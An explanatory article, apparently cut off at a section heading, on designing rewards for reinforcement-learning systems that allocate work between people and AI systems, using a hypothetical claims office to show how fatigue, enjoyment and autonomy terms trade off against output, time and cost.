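# Reward Design for Learning Systems That Allocate Work: Combining Human Well-Being with Productivity

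## How a learning system assigns work and what its reward tells it

An allocator is a system that decides which person, robot or AI system does each task. Some allocators follow rules that an engineer wrote. Others use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out choices, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the choices that bring higher rewards. Engineers who use this method specify how to calculate the reward, and the allocator learns from it how to assign tasks.

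An allocator usually has a composite reward, which combines several terms such as output quality, time and cost. One term often dominates. For example, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allocates warehouse containers to human or robotic workstations with throughput as the main objective. Quality, time and cost all describe productivity, but a designer can also add a well-being term for the effect of the work on the people who do it. This term needs a weight and a measure that still reflects well-being when the learner raises it by any means available.

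### One decision in a claims office

At a hypothetical insurance office, one worker and one AI system settle claims. Each day the office receives 12 hard cases and 20 routine ones, and an allocator assigns each case to the worker or the AI system.

| Case | Done by | Chance of a correct decision | Time | Cost | Added fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Worker | 95% | 10 minutes | £5.00 | 0.10 |
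| Hard | AI system | 70% | 1 minute | £0.50 | none |
| Routine | Worker | 97% | 5 minutes | £2.50 | 0.05 |
| Routine | AI system | 96% | 1 minute | £0.50 | none |

Fatigue here is a score that starts the day at zero and rises with each case the worker takes. It never falls during the day, which is a simplification, since people recover during breaks. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes the same simplification for an allocator that passes each image either to a human expert or to an AI classifier. It treats recovery within a session as negligible and resets fatigue between sessions to approximate a night's rest.

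Suppose a hard case arrives in mid-afternoon, when the worker's fatigue is 0.80. The allocator bases its choice on the state, which consists of the case's difficulty, the worker's fatigue, and the number of cases still to come. Its two possible actions are to assign the case to the worker or to the AI system. After the decision it receives a reward, which for now is 1 if the claim was settled correctly and 0 if not. Then the state changes. If the worker took the case, fatigue is 0.90 when the next claim arrives; if the AI system took it, fatigue is still 0.80.

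Because one assignment alters the situation in which the next one happens, a learner that chased only the immediate reward could do badly over a whole day. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present decision, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten decisions away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and at γ = 0 only the reward for the present decision counts.

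The policy is the rule that links states to actions. It usually gives each possible action a probability. For a hard case at fatigue 0.80, for example, it might assign the case to the worker 60% of the time. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

A simple learning rule shows how the search proceeds, considering only hard claims and leaving later cases aside. The allocator keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Here the scores are equal, so each action has a probability of 50%, and rewards have averaged 0.8 so far. The allocator picks the worker, the decision is correct, and the reward of 1 is 0.2 above the average. The rule multiplies this difference by a small step size, such as 0.1, and by the 0.5 probability of choosing the AI system instead. It adds the result, 0.01, to the worker's score and subtracts it from the AI system's.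 The probability of choosing the worker next time rises from 50% to 50.5%. If the worker had made a mistake, the reward of 0 would have been 0.8 below the average, and the probability would have dropped to 48%.

A single case is therefore weak evidence, and a mistake changes the policy more than a success does. But the worker is right on 95% of hard cases and the AI system on 70%, so over many claims the probability of choosing the worker gradually rises, without anyone having to specify that the worker is better at hard cases. For a sequence of decisions, the same kind of rule works with the return in place of the single reward, so the update for each assignment also depends on the rewards that follow it.

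### A reward made of correctness, cost and delay

Language-model orchestrators are a current example of learned allocators. An orchestrator takes a question or a job, breaks it into steps, and hands each step to another model or a piece of software. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator from a language model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). In each of up to 50 turns, it reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result. The tools include web search, a program that runs code, specialised mathematics and coding models, and GPT-5, a stronger and more expensive general model from OpenAI.

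The reward applies to a complete attempt at a task and has these terms:

- correctness: 1 if the attempt solved the task, 0 if it did not;
- cost: minus the dollars spent on computation;
- delay: minus the time on the clock;
- tool preference: the number of calls to each tool, so that a user who wants private local search, for instance, can favour it over the open web.

Su and colleagues rescale each term to between 0 and 1 across a batch of attempts at the same task. They multiply each term by a weight between 0 and 1, taken from the user's preferences, and add up the results. An attempt that fails to solve the task receives zero, however cheap and quick it was. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely, using the same sort of comparison as in the claims office.

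The rescaling makes the trade-off between quality and cost depend on the batch. If every attempt in a batch solves the task, correctness doesn't vary, so the formula sets that term to zero and only cost, delay and tool preference determine which attempts score higher. A dollar of cost also has no fixed effect on the reward, because the formula compares each attempt's cost with that of the others in its batch.

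The method gets correct answers cheaply. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from many disciplines, the trained orchestrator scored 37.1%, against 35.1% for GPT-5 with basic tools. Averaged over that benchmark and a second one, the orchestrator cost 9.2 cents and took 8.2 minutes, against 30.2 cents and 19.8 minutes for GPT-5. The training mattered as much as the tools. When Su and colleagues merely instructed GPT-5 to act as the orchestrator, with access to the specialised and general models, it sent most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini and scored 21.2%.

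Orchestrators from 2026 use much the same ingredients. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, give perhaps the plainest version. Each call to a worker j brings a reward of −λcⱼ, where cⱼ is the price of the call and λ is the weight on cost; stopping brings a score R between 0 and 1 for the finished task. The return is R minus λ times the total price of the calls. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, add delay:

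reward = λ_S · S/S₀ − λ_t · T − λ_c · C

S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, T is the delay in seconds, and C is the cost in dollars. S₀ is a target for average accuracy, and training raises the weight λ_S whenever accuracy drops below it. On a set of school mathematics problems, the system took 11.7 seconds per question, while the fastest competing trained orchestrator took 32.3. Both answered between 93% and 94% correctly.

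None of these rewards includes a term for the workers' interests, and none needs one, because the workers are programs. ToolOrchestra has a preference term, but it serves the person who asked the question. The same formulas could be applied unchanged to human workers, and would then represent each person only by their accuracy, delay and cost.

### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

In the claims office, a reward of that kind uses the columns for correctness, time and cost, but not the one for fatigue. If the worker's fatigue for a hard case were 0.50 instead of 0.10, retraining the allocator would produce the same assignments, because its rewards would not change. Recording fatigue in the state would make no difference either, because the allocator could observe fatigue but its reward would still not depend on it.

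The cost term does spare the worker some cases, but only by accident. In the table, each minute worked adds 0.01 points of fatigue and 50 pence in wages, so discouraging the use of paid time also limits fatigue. If the worker's pay were cut, this protection would weaken, and the reward would favour sending more cases to the same tired person.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-Orch*, ran the equivalent experiment on cost. They trained an orchestrator with separate rewards for performance, low cost and well-formed plans, then trained another version without the cost reward. They counted the tokens (the word fragments in which language models produce text) that the workers generated, weighting them by price. Without the cost reward, this count rose by 82% on mathematics problems, 73% on simulated household and shopping tasks and 24% on research questions, while performance fell by between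 0.7 and 1.7 percentage points. Removing the reward for saving tokens was enough to increase waste, even though nothing rewarded waste. A claims handler's exhaustion may be harder to notice than wasted tokens, which appear on a bill.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that an objective covering only one aspect of the surroundings may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. A learner may then cause a large disruption for a tiny gain on its task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) extends this argument with a theorem about objectives that omit features people value.

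A factor left out of the reward can still influence the policy if it affects something the reward includes. This exception matters a good deal for human workers. Zhang and colleagues reward their allocator only for accuracy and separately limit how many cases go to the human. But the state includes the number of cases the expert has already handled, which affects how often the expert is right. One of their simulated experts starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to a peak of 95%, then declines towards 50% as the cases accumulate. An easy case sent to this expert early on can reduce their accuracy on a difficult case later, so the allocator can learn to hold the expert back.

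Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, apply the same logic to simulated operators who supervise robots. Fatigue builds up with workload, fades with rest, and changes how much an operator's control helps a robot. The reward is the value of missions completed on time, minus penalties for unfinished work and poor coordination. Rest is one of the available actions, but it raises the reward only through the missions that a rested operator later helps complete.

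This protects workers only as one looks after a tool, for the sake of the work, and it fails in predictable cases. Someone who stays accurate by sheer effort and goes home exhausted gets no relief, because the reward does not fall. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, the fatigue added by a session's final case does not lower the allocator's reward either, however tired the expert is by then, because no later case follows in that session and the next one starts afresh. The claims office, as the table stands, lacks even this indirect protection, since the worker's accuracy does not fall as fatigue rises.

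### The Manager Agent proposal

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from the London company DeepFlow, does include people among the workers. It proposes a "Manager Agent" that would break a goal into tasks, assign them to human and AI workers, follow progress, revise the plan and report to the stakeholder, the person on whose behalf the work is done. The agent's reward would come mainly from completing the job. It could also include time, cost and quality, weighted by the stakeholder's preferences. Breaking a rule would bring a penalty, a large one if the rule was meant to hold without exception.

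Even those goals were hard to achieve together. Masters and colleagues tested managers based on GPT-5, prompted rather than trained for the job, on 20 simulated workflows. A manager that reasoned step by step scored 0.31 out of 1 on achieving the goal and 0.59 on keeping to the constraints. One that assigned every task at the start scored higher on the goal (0.50) but lower on the constraints (0.48). The human workers were simulated, and none of the five reported measures covered how the work affected them.

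In their discussion of ethics, Masters and colleagues also want the manager's objective to include formal fairness criteria, alongside efficiency and quality, so that it does not learn to give the interesting work to one group and the tedious work to another. They point out that it can be worth giving a person a task to help them learn, keep a skill or stay in touch with colleagues. They warn about surveillance and about human workers being blamed for failures of the whole system. The formal model does not yet cover these concerns. Its description of a worker includes capabilities, current assignments, availability and cost rate, but not how the worker is faring.

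## What "well-being" can mean in a reward, and how each meaning is measured

A designer who wants an allocator to account for its workers' well-being first has to decide what to measure. Factory studies usually measure physical fatigue. A designer could also measure mental strain, enjoyment, freedom or a sense of purpose, which don't always rise and fall together. The choice depends partly on why the worker's state should affect the reward.

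### Fatigue as a cause of mistakes and fatigue as a harm

A signal about a person, such as fatigue, can play an instrumental or a final role in a reward. In an instrumental role, fatigue counts only for its effect on something else in the reward, such as the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reward. It plays a final role when the reward treats it as bad in itself, even if the work does not suffer.

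The difference matters when a worker is exhausted but still accurate. Suppose the last hard case of the day reaches the claims office when the worker's fatigue is 0.90. Under a reward for correctness alone, the worker still gets the case, with an expected reward of 0.95 against 0.70 for the AI system. If the reward also has a final term that subtracts w points for each unit of added fatigue, the worker's expected reward falls to 0.95 − 0.10w, because a hard case adds 0.10 to fatigue. The AI system then gets the case once w exceeds 2.5.

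Xue, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Safe reinforcement learning with online filtering for fatigue-predictive human-robot task planning*, combine both roles in a simulated factory that makes air-conditioning ducts. There, a task takes longer when the worker is tired:

time = normal time × (1 + 0.3 · ln(1 + F))

F is fatigue on a scale from 0 to 1. At F = 0.95 a ten-minute task takes 12 minutes, so rewarding an allocator for finishing early already encourages it to let people rest. Xue and colleagues also bar any task that would push a worker's predicted fatigue past a limit. If the 0.3 were 0, tired people would work as fast as rested ones, and only this limit would still protect them. Designers can run the same check on any allocator in simulation by switching off the effect of fatigue on output, retraining, and checking whether the policy still eases the load on tired workers.

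Exhaustion can eventually affect the work, so a reward calculated over several years would turn some final concerns into instrumental ones, though not all. *Ergonomic human-robot collaboration in industry* (Lorenzini, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2023) links physical and mental health problems at work to disability, sick leave and early retirement, all of which cost employers money. But if an agency worker's contract ends on Friday, the employer never bears the later loss of output, and exhaustion on Thursday is just as unpleasant.

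### Three theories of what is good for a worker

A final term needs an account of what is good for a person. Philosophers usually sort these accounts into three families. On a hedonist theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their experiences feel good. On a desire theory, it goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On an objective-list theory, some things, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

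The well-being term would measure something different under each theory. A hedonist designer would collect ratings of how people feel while they work. A desire theorist would compare the assignments people get with the ones they ask for. An objective-list theorist would keep separate scores for health, use of skill and control over one's work, and would then have to weigh them against one another.

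A claims handler's job might change to approving decisions the AI system has already made. The work is easy, and she chats and listens to music all day, so the hedonist score is high. But she keeps asking for hard cases, so the desire score is low. The objective-list score is also low, because the job uses little of her skill. After a year she gets used to this and stops asking. The desire score rises because her desires now match her job, but the objective-list score stays the same, or drops if her skill has faded.

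Ordinary exhaustion is bad on all three theories because it feels unpleasant, most people want to avoid it, and it can damage health. A designer who measures fatigue can therefore put off choosing among the theories. Xue and colleagues give a more practical reason for concentrating on physical fatigue: researchers have already studied it extensively and built mathematical models of it.

### How fatigue builds and fades

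Physical fatigue is the temporary loss of capacity that follows muscular effort. Xue and colleagues take their model of it from earlier research on work and rest. It has two rules:

- one step of work: F becomes F + (1 − F)(1 − e^−λ)
- one step of rest: F becomes F · e^−μ

The parameter λ sets how tiring the task is, and μ sets how fast the person recovers. Each step of work closes a fixed share of the gap between current fatigue and 1, and each step of rest removes a fixed share of current fatigue.

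For loading a flange, the rim that joins two ducts, onto a welding station, Xue and colleagues set λ at 0.36. Since e^−0.36 is about 0.698, each step closes 30.2% of the gap between the worker's current fatigue and the maximum of 1. A rested worker's fatigue rises from 0 to 0.302 after one step, 0.513 after two, 0.660 after three and 0.944 after eight. Recovery is much slower. With μ at 0.015, a step of rest removes 1.5% of current fatigue, so a worker at 0.660 drops to 0.651. That worker needs 17 steps of rest to undo the third step of loading and 46 to halve the fatigue.

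Activating the welding station's control code has a λ of 0.03, while loading a bent duct has a λ of 0.45. A worker walking between stations recovers with a μ of only 0.006. To represent differences between workers, Xue and colleagues multiply λ by 1.2 for a "weak" worker and by 0.8 for a "strong" one, so the first step of flange loading raises the weak worker's fatigue to 0.351 and the strong worker's to 0.250.

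Because the fatigue curve flattens near its maximum, a step of flange loading adds 0.287 to the fatigue of someone at 0.05, but only 0.015 to that of someone at 0.95. If the reward subtracts points for added fatigue, the penalty is therefore smallest for assigning the work to someone who is already exhausted, although that person may be suffering more with every step. A limit on F can block such an assignment regardless of the penalty.

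Xue and colleagues chose these parameters for a simulation, guided by earlier modelling work, and did not measure them on duct workers. In the simulation, the allocator doesn't know the parameters and has to estimate them. It starts with guesses that are typically about 20% off and spreads 500 candidate values around each guess. It uses each candidate to predict the worker's next fatigue reading, gives more weight to those that predict well, and drops those that predict poorly. The weighted average becomes the new estimate. This technique, called a particle filter, estimated λ more accurately than the two alternatives tested, though it did worse on μ.

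The readings were unusually accurate, however, because the simulator supplied the true value of F plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also held up in tests with more noise, but no instrument in a real workplace measures F directly. Somebody has to infer it from movements, muscle activity, pulse or answers to questions, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a physical deployment would need accurate real-time monitoring.

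A single number for fatigue also doesn't show which part of the body is tired. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review of how people and robots share work, describes an allocator that stores fatigue as six numbers tied to the joints. The allocator looks for tasks predicted to strain different joints from those already strained. Six numbers still don't capture lasting harm, because enough rest brings F back close to zero but may not heal a strained tendon.

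### Posture scores and the risk of injury

Injury risk is the chance that work will do lasting damage, most often to muscles, tendons, joints or the back. About three in five workers in the European Union have such a disorder, according to figures Lorenzini and colleagues quote from the EU's occupational safety agency. The damage can take years to appear, which is too late for an allocator that makes decisions every few seconds, so engineers use posture as a proxy.

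Two widely used posture scores are RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment) and REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment). For RULA, an observer compares the angle of each body part with a chart. An upper arm that hangs close to the body scores 1, and one raised beyond 90 degrees scores 4. The observer combines the points for arm and wrist in one table and those for neck, trunk and legs in another, then adds points for heavy loads and for static or repeated work. The final score runs from 1, for an acceptable posture, to 7, for one that needs to be changed immediately. REBA scores the whole body in a similar way, from 1 to 15.

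These methods are cheap and don't interfere with the work. But Lorenzini and colleagues find that observational posture methods suit only fairly static or repetitive jobs and need trained experts, and that results can depend on who does the scoring. An allocator also needs scores during the work, whereas observers usually produce them afterwards from recordings or notes. Several research groups have automated RULA and REBA with motion data to remove that delay, but automation doesn't remove the limits of the scoring charts.

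In *Human-centered industry 5.0 technologies for occupational risk reduction*, Risco-Ojeda, Moreno-Rojo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 studies, some of which reported accuracies above 95% for ergonomic assessment. They warn against reading such figures as an overall effect, because the technologies and test methods differed widely. They also point to a reliance on laboratory tests and a lack of studies that follow workers over time. Even if a camera system gives the same RULA score as an expert 95% of the time, how well it predicts injury still depends on how well RULA predicts it.

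Workers with the same score can face different risks because their bodies differ. Two warehouse workers who reach for the same shelf at the same angle get the same score, even if one has an old shoulder injury.

### A muscle-force model and a trial with eight people

*Towards human-centric manufacturing* (You and Ji, 2025) describes a system that estimates exertion from the individual worker's movements. The system controls a robot that takes turns with a person to assemble a product, and it is meant to leave the person the less tiring steps. Motion sensors on the chest, shoulder blade, upper arm, forearm and hand record how the worker moves, and a camera detects whether the worker is holding a component so that the system can add its weight. A neural network then estimates the force in each of 20 muscles, because a detailed simulation of the skeleton and muscles would be too slow to run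 during the work.

The exertion e of each muscle follows these equations:

- de/dt = (1 − e) · f/c, when the force f is at or above a threshold
- de/dt = −e · 0.5/c, when it is below the threshold

Here c is the muscle's resistance to fatigue. The curve has the same shape as the fatigue model of Xue and colleagues, but the estimated force replaces the fixed λ. A heavy component therefore raises exertion faster than a light one, without anyone rating the tasks in advance.

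The index in You and Ji's paper is the average of the 20 values plus the highest value. If 19 muscles are at 0.1 and one is at 0.8, the average is only 0.135, but the index is 0.935. They include the highest value because overloading one muscle can cause a disorder even when the rest of the body is fresh.

The robot's reward is 10 for a finished product, minus 1 for each step, minus 20 times any rise in the exertion index. In simulated assemblies of a desktop computer, the trained policy took 6.1 steps on average and the index rose by 1.62. That gives 10 − 6.1 − 32.4 = −28.5, which agrees with the average reward of −28.44 that You and Ji report. The exertion penalty is therefore the largest term in the reward. The reward also treats lower exertion as a goal in itself, since the penalty applies even if tired muscles work just as fast and as well. However, the simulation provides no evidence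 about people, because You and Ji generated its exertion values at random.

In their laboratory trial, six men and two women, aged 23 to 35, each assembled a nine-part computer five times with the trained robot and five times with a robot that picked its tasks at random. They worked with the two robots in random order, with a ten-minute break between, and did not know which was which. The parts weighed up to 3 kg. Afterwards the participants rated their exertion on a 0-to-10 version of the Borg scale.

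| Measure | Random robot | Trained robot | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg rating | 4.56 | 2.31 | 49% |
| Muscle-force index | 0.37 | 0.32 | 13.5% |

You and Ji give the second reduction as 15.63%, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower value instead of the baseline. Both differences were statistically significant by the conventional threshold, although the difference in the index only narrowly met it (p = 0.0456). The random robot was also a weak comparison. A fixed rule that the robot always takes the heaviest available part might have done as well as the learned policy, but the trial did not test such a rule.

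The two measures show an effect in the same direction but of different sizes, and neither is obviously the right one. The Borg rating records how hard the work felt, which is what matters on a hedonist view of well-being, but the participants gave it from memory at the end. The index tracks the load on the muscles, which matters more for injury, but it leaves out the contact forces of pushing parts into place. It also covers only the right side of the upper body, so a worker who shifted the load to the left arm would appear to recover.

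### Mental workload

Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and memory. The usual measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. In the simplest version, the score is the average of the six ratings. A claims handler who rates a complicated fraud case 80, 10, 60, 70, 50 and 30, in that order, gives it a score of 50.

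Questionnaires are cheap and fit almost any job. But Lorenzini and colleagues report that many factors can influence subjective ratings, and that several studies found their validity and reliability too low for decisions about changing the work. Answering questionnaires also interrupts the work. An allocator could ask for ratings at the end of a shift, but asking after each of 30 claims would be impractical.

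A lower score is not always better for the worker either. Suppose the same handler scores 20 for a night spent watching a screen on which nothing happens. She may have found the fraud case absorbing and the night miserable. Xue and colleagues note that psychological fatigue can come from boredom as well as from demanding tasks, so an allocator that only minimised mental workload could tire people out by boring them.

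Measuring bodily signals avoids the interruption. When people concentrate hard, their heart rate tends to rise, their pupils tend to widen, and their patterns of blinking and gaze change. But each of these signals also responds to other things, as when climbing stairs raises the heart rate or dim light widens the pupils. You and Ji note that a person's physiology can also affect how accurately heart rate and the electrical activity of muscles indicate exertion.

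To interpret such signals, a program needs examples with known levels of workload. *GAZELOAD A Multimodal Eye-Tracking Dataset for Mental Workload in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) contains recordings of people working with two real robots at three workload levels. At the low level, participants watched one robot for deviations and placed parts precisely for the other. At the medium level, they had to find and fix faults. At the high level, both robots developed faults at overlapping times, so participants had to divide their attention.

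The level here describes the task, and the same task can strain a novice but barely occupy an expert. People also use their eyes and hands differently at different levels, so a program that tells the levels apart may have learned to recognise the activity rather than how demanding it is. It could then fail in a workplace where the demanding activity looks calm.

Urrea (2025), in *Hybrid Deep Learning-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Human-Robot Task Allocation in Industry 5.0*, connects bodily signals to an allocator that gives each assembly task to a person, a robot or both together. A neural network takes in signals for heart rate, blinking, posture and wrist movement and sorts the worker into one of nine states, which combine three levels of fatigue with three of skill. The allocator uses this state to choose, and its reward is:

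reward = 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × workload + 0.2 × safety

Each assignment adds to the workload by a formula that gives heart-rate variability a weight of 0.48, wrist movement 0.31 and blink rate 0.21.

The network identified the state correctly 92% of the time, but the data did not come from people. A script drew fatigue values from a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and the sensor signals were synthetic too. The 92% therefore measures how well the network recovers values that a program put into the data. Urrea counts fatigue of 0.40 and above as high, which covers about 80% of that bell curve, so a program that always answered "high" would get the fatigue level right about four times out of five.

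In the simulation, Urrea's allocator completed 21% more tasks than a set of fixed rules and left the worker with 7% less fatigue (4.25 units against 4.56). Without the fatigue signal, the same allocator left the worker with 4.90 units. A simpler learner with the same reward and no fatigue signal left the worker with only 3.73 units, but it completed fewer tasks (53.8 a minute against 60.5 for Urrea's allocator). The signal therefore helped Urrea's allocator reduce fatigue, but the allocator still did not achieve the lowest fatigue, because its reward also rewarded throughput.

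Of the allocators that respond to a person's state, few have had a real person in the loop:

| Study | Human signal | Where its values came from |
|---|---|---|
| You and Ji | Exertion of 20 muscles | Random numbers in simulation; motion sensors on eight people in the trial |
| Xue and colleagues | Fatigue F | Equations in a simulated factory |
| Urrea | Heart rate, blinking, posture, wrist movement | Synthetic data |
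| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy as cases accumulate | Simulated experts |
| Yuan and colleagues | Fatigue of robot operators | Simulated operators |

The review of role allocation also describes a robot that shares a physical task with a person. The robot follows the person's lead at first, then takes over more of the effort as electrical signals from the person's shoulder muscles indicate fatigue. This method adjusts how the two share one task, but it does not choose who gets which task.

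### Enjoyment, and which tasks AI is likely to take

None of these allocators has a term for enjoyment, meaning how pleasant the work is while someone does it. The usual way to measure enjoyment is to ask workers. Software that inferred it from their faces would make asking unnecessary, but some places restrict emotion sensing at work by law.

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied such questions to individual tasks in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*. They asked 202 American workers to rate tasks from their own occupations on a scale of 1 to 5, using 33 statements and questions about happiness, freedom, relationships, usefulness and other aspects of the work. This gave ratings for 171 tasks. They extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, answer as if it were a worker in each occupation.

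They then compared tasks that AI is likely to affect with tasks that it is not, using an index based on patents. The comparison covered 3,179 tasks in the first group and 2,349 in the second, and allowed each occupation and sector its own baseline. Seven aspects differed by at least 0.1 points:

| Aspect of the task | Tasks likely to be exposed to AI, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Needs new ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
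| Brings happiness or positive feelings | +0.13 |
| Leaves freedom in how to do it | +0.11 |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |
| Needs awareness of others' emotions | −0.21 |
| Builds relationships | −0.15 |
| Gives a sense of social support | −0.11 |

An allocator that gave AI systems every task they can do would thus take the happier tasks from workers slightly more often than the others. This finding depends on averages over thousands of tasks, because GPT-4o's rating of a single task differed from a worker's by 1.10 points on average, several times more than any difference in the table. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the workers' own ratings of the 171 tasks, the pattern held for six of the seven aspects. The exception was creativity, which has the largest difference in the table.

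The support for GPT-4o as a stand-in is also weaker than it first looks. Adding its ratings to the workers' raised a standard measure of agreement by 0.108, from 0.634 to 0.742. But when Ranjit and colleagues shuffled its ratings among the tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079. Most of the gain therefore came from having another steady rater rather than from GPT-4o's judgement of particular tasks.

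Exposure also does not determine how a job will feel afterwards. A handler who no longer drafts letters and spends more time with distressed customers may be less cheerful but find the work more worthwhile. The survey rated tasks as they are now and did not follow anyone through such a change.

Even accurate ratings of separate tasks could mislead an allocator, because how much someone enjoys a task also depends on what else they have been doing. Suppose a worker rates investigating a suspicious claim at 5 and filing reports at 2. An allocator rewarded for the sum of these ratings would assign that worker only investigations. But the worker would probably enjoy the fortieth investigation in a row less than the first, and might by then prefer to file a report.

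### Autonomy and meaning

Autonomy is control over what one does, when and how. Ranjit and colleagues measure one part of it by asking whether a worker is free to decide how to do a task. The question comes from a long-standing theory of job design, which links this freedom to feeling responsible for the result.

A worker can rate her control over single tasks highly and still have very little control over the job as a whole. An investigator may be free to handle each claim in any way she likes, while the allocator determines which claims she gets, in what order and how many. Averaging her ratings of single tasks would miss this restriction, because it comes from how the claims are assigned. A designer could instead count how often workers are allowed to refuse an assignment or choose between two. That measure fails if refusing lowers a worker's pay or standing, because few workers will dare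 to refuse even when they are allowed to.

The system in You and Ji's study protects autonomy without measuring it. Participants could assemble the parts in any order the product allowed, and the robot had to adapt. The robot trained with a simulated person who chose tasks at random, so that it would not depend on any particular sequence. Autonomy is a fixed feature of this system, so the robot cannot trade it for a better score. This works because the robot chooses only its own tasks. An allocator that also assigns tasks to people has to restrict their choices to some extent.

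Meaning is the sense that work is worthwhile or serves a purpose. Ranjit and colleagues ask whether a task feels meaningful and whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it. The second question draws on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of jobs that even the people who do them consider pointless. The first question is not among the seven items that differed with exposure to AI, so the study's evidence is more about joy and freedom than meaning.

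Meaning can also change while the task stays the same. Ranjit and colleagues recount a study of NASA in the 1960s, where leaders set out the steps between everyday work and a Moon landing, and staff came to describe their daily tasks as putting a man on the Moon. The staff gained meaning if meaning is a feeling, but if it depends on what the work contributes, they gained it only to the extent that the story was true. If an insurer told its claims handlers that every form they approve protects a family, they might rate their work as more meaningful even if nobody ever reads the forms.

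## Adding output, time, cost and well-being into one number

Designers usually build a composite reward as a weighted sum: they multiply each term by a weight and add up the results, with a minus sign for anything the allocator should reduce. A well-being term fits into the sum like any other:

reward = w₁ · output − w₂ · time − w₃ · cost − w₄ · strain

Each weight sets a price, and the allocator applies that price to every assignment it makes.

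### Solving the claims office

Suppose the designer of the claims office chooses this reward for each case:

reward = correct − 0.01 · minutes − 0.02 · pounds − w · fatigue

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake, "fatigue" is the amount the case adds, and the designer still has to choose w. The earlier figures for accuracy, time, cost and fatigue give these expected rewards:

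| Case | Worker | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.95 − 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.10w = 0.75 − 0.10w | 0.70 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.68 |
| Routine | 0.97 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05w = 0.87 − 0.05w | 0.96 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.94 |

The worker's accuracy doesn't fall with fatigue in this office, so the allocator can judge each case separately. On hard cases the worker is ahead while w is below 0.7, and the AI system is ahead once w is above 0.7. Since every hard case has the same figures, all 12 switch at once:

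| Result of one day | w below 0.7 | w above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases for the worker | 12 | 0 |
| Expected correct decisions | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Total time | 140 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Total cost | £70 | £16 |
| Worker's fatigue at the end | 1.20 | 0 |

No weight w makes the reward for giving the worker six of the 12 hard cases higher than the reward for every other split. Each hard case assigned to the worker changes the day's reward by 0.07 − 0.10w, so the reward is highest when the worker gets all 12 if w is below 0.7, and none if w is above 0.7. When w is exactly 0.7, every split earns the same reward, so the learner could end up with any of them.

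A designer who wants the worker to do some of the hard cases can make fatigue count for more as it builds up. Suppose the penalty is w times the square of the day's total fatigue, and all rewards in the day count equally. The first hard case raises the square from 0 to 0.01, the fifth from 0.16 to 0.25, and the twelfth from 1.21 to 1.44. With w at 0.7, the fifth case adds 0.063 to the penalty, less than the 0.07 it brings in, but the sixth adds 0.077, so the worker gets five hard cases. With w at 0.35, the worker gets ten.

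The AI system gets the routine cases at any weight w of zero or more, because it is ahead by 0.07 before the fatigue term applies, and that term can only widen its lead. The worker therefore gets only hard cases, or no cases at all. The reward can't account for any rest the worker might get from an occasional easy case, because the fatigue column adds 0.05 for every routine case. The worker would get routine cases only if w were below −1.4, which would mean rewarding the allocator for tiring the worker. A designer who wants to keep some variety in the job has to add a term for it.

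### Why the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate

The reward in the claims office gives one point for a correct decision and subtracts 0.02 for each pound spent, so a correct decision is worth £50. With w at 0.7, one unit of fatigue is worth 0.7/0.02 = £35, and the 0.10 that a hard case adds is worth £3.50. Multiplying all four weights by ten would multiply every reward by ten and leave the best assignments unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios between the weights.

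A designer can't judge the weight on fatigue, w, apart from the other terms. Under a reward for correctness and fatigue alone, the worker kept the hard cases until w reached 2.5. Adding time and cost lowers that threshold to 0.7, because those terms put the worker 0.18 behind the AI system before fatigue is counted. The threshold also depends on wages. If the office halved the worker's pay, a hard case would bring 0.80 − 0.10w and the threshold would rise to 1.2. With w at 1, the allocator would give the worker none of the hard cases before the pay cut and all 12 after it.

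Wages and fatigue both rise in proportion to the minutes worked, so a fatigue term with w = 0.7 affects the allocator in the same way as a pay rise of 35 pence a minute, although the worker does not receive the money.

### Units and normalisation

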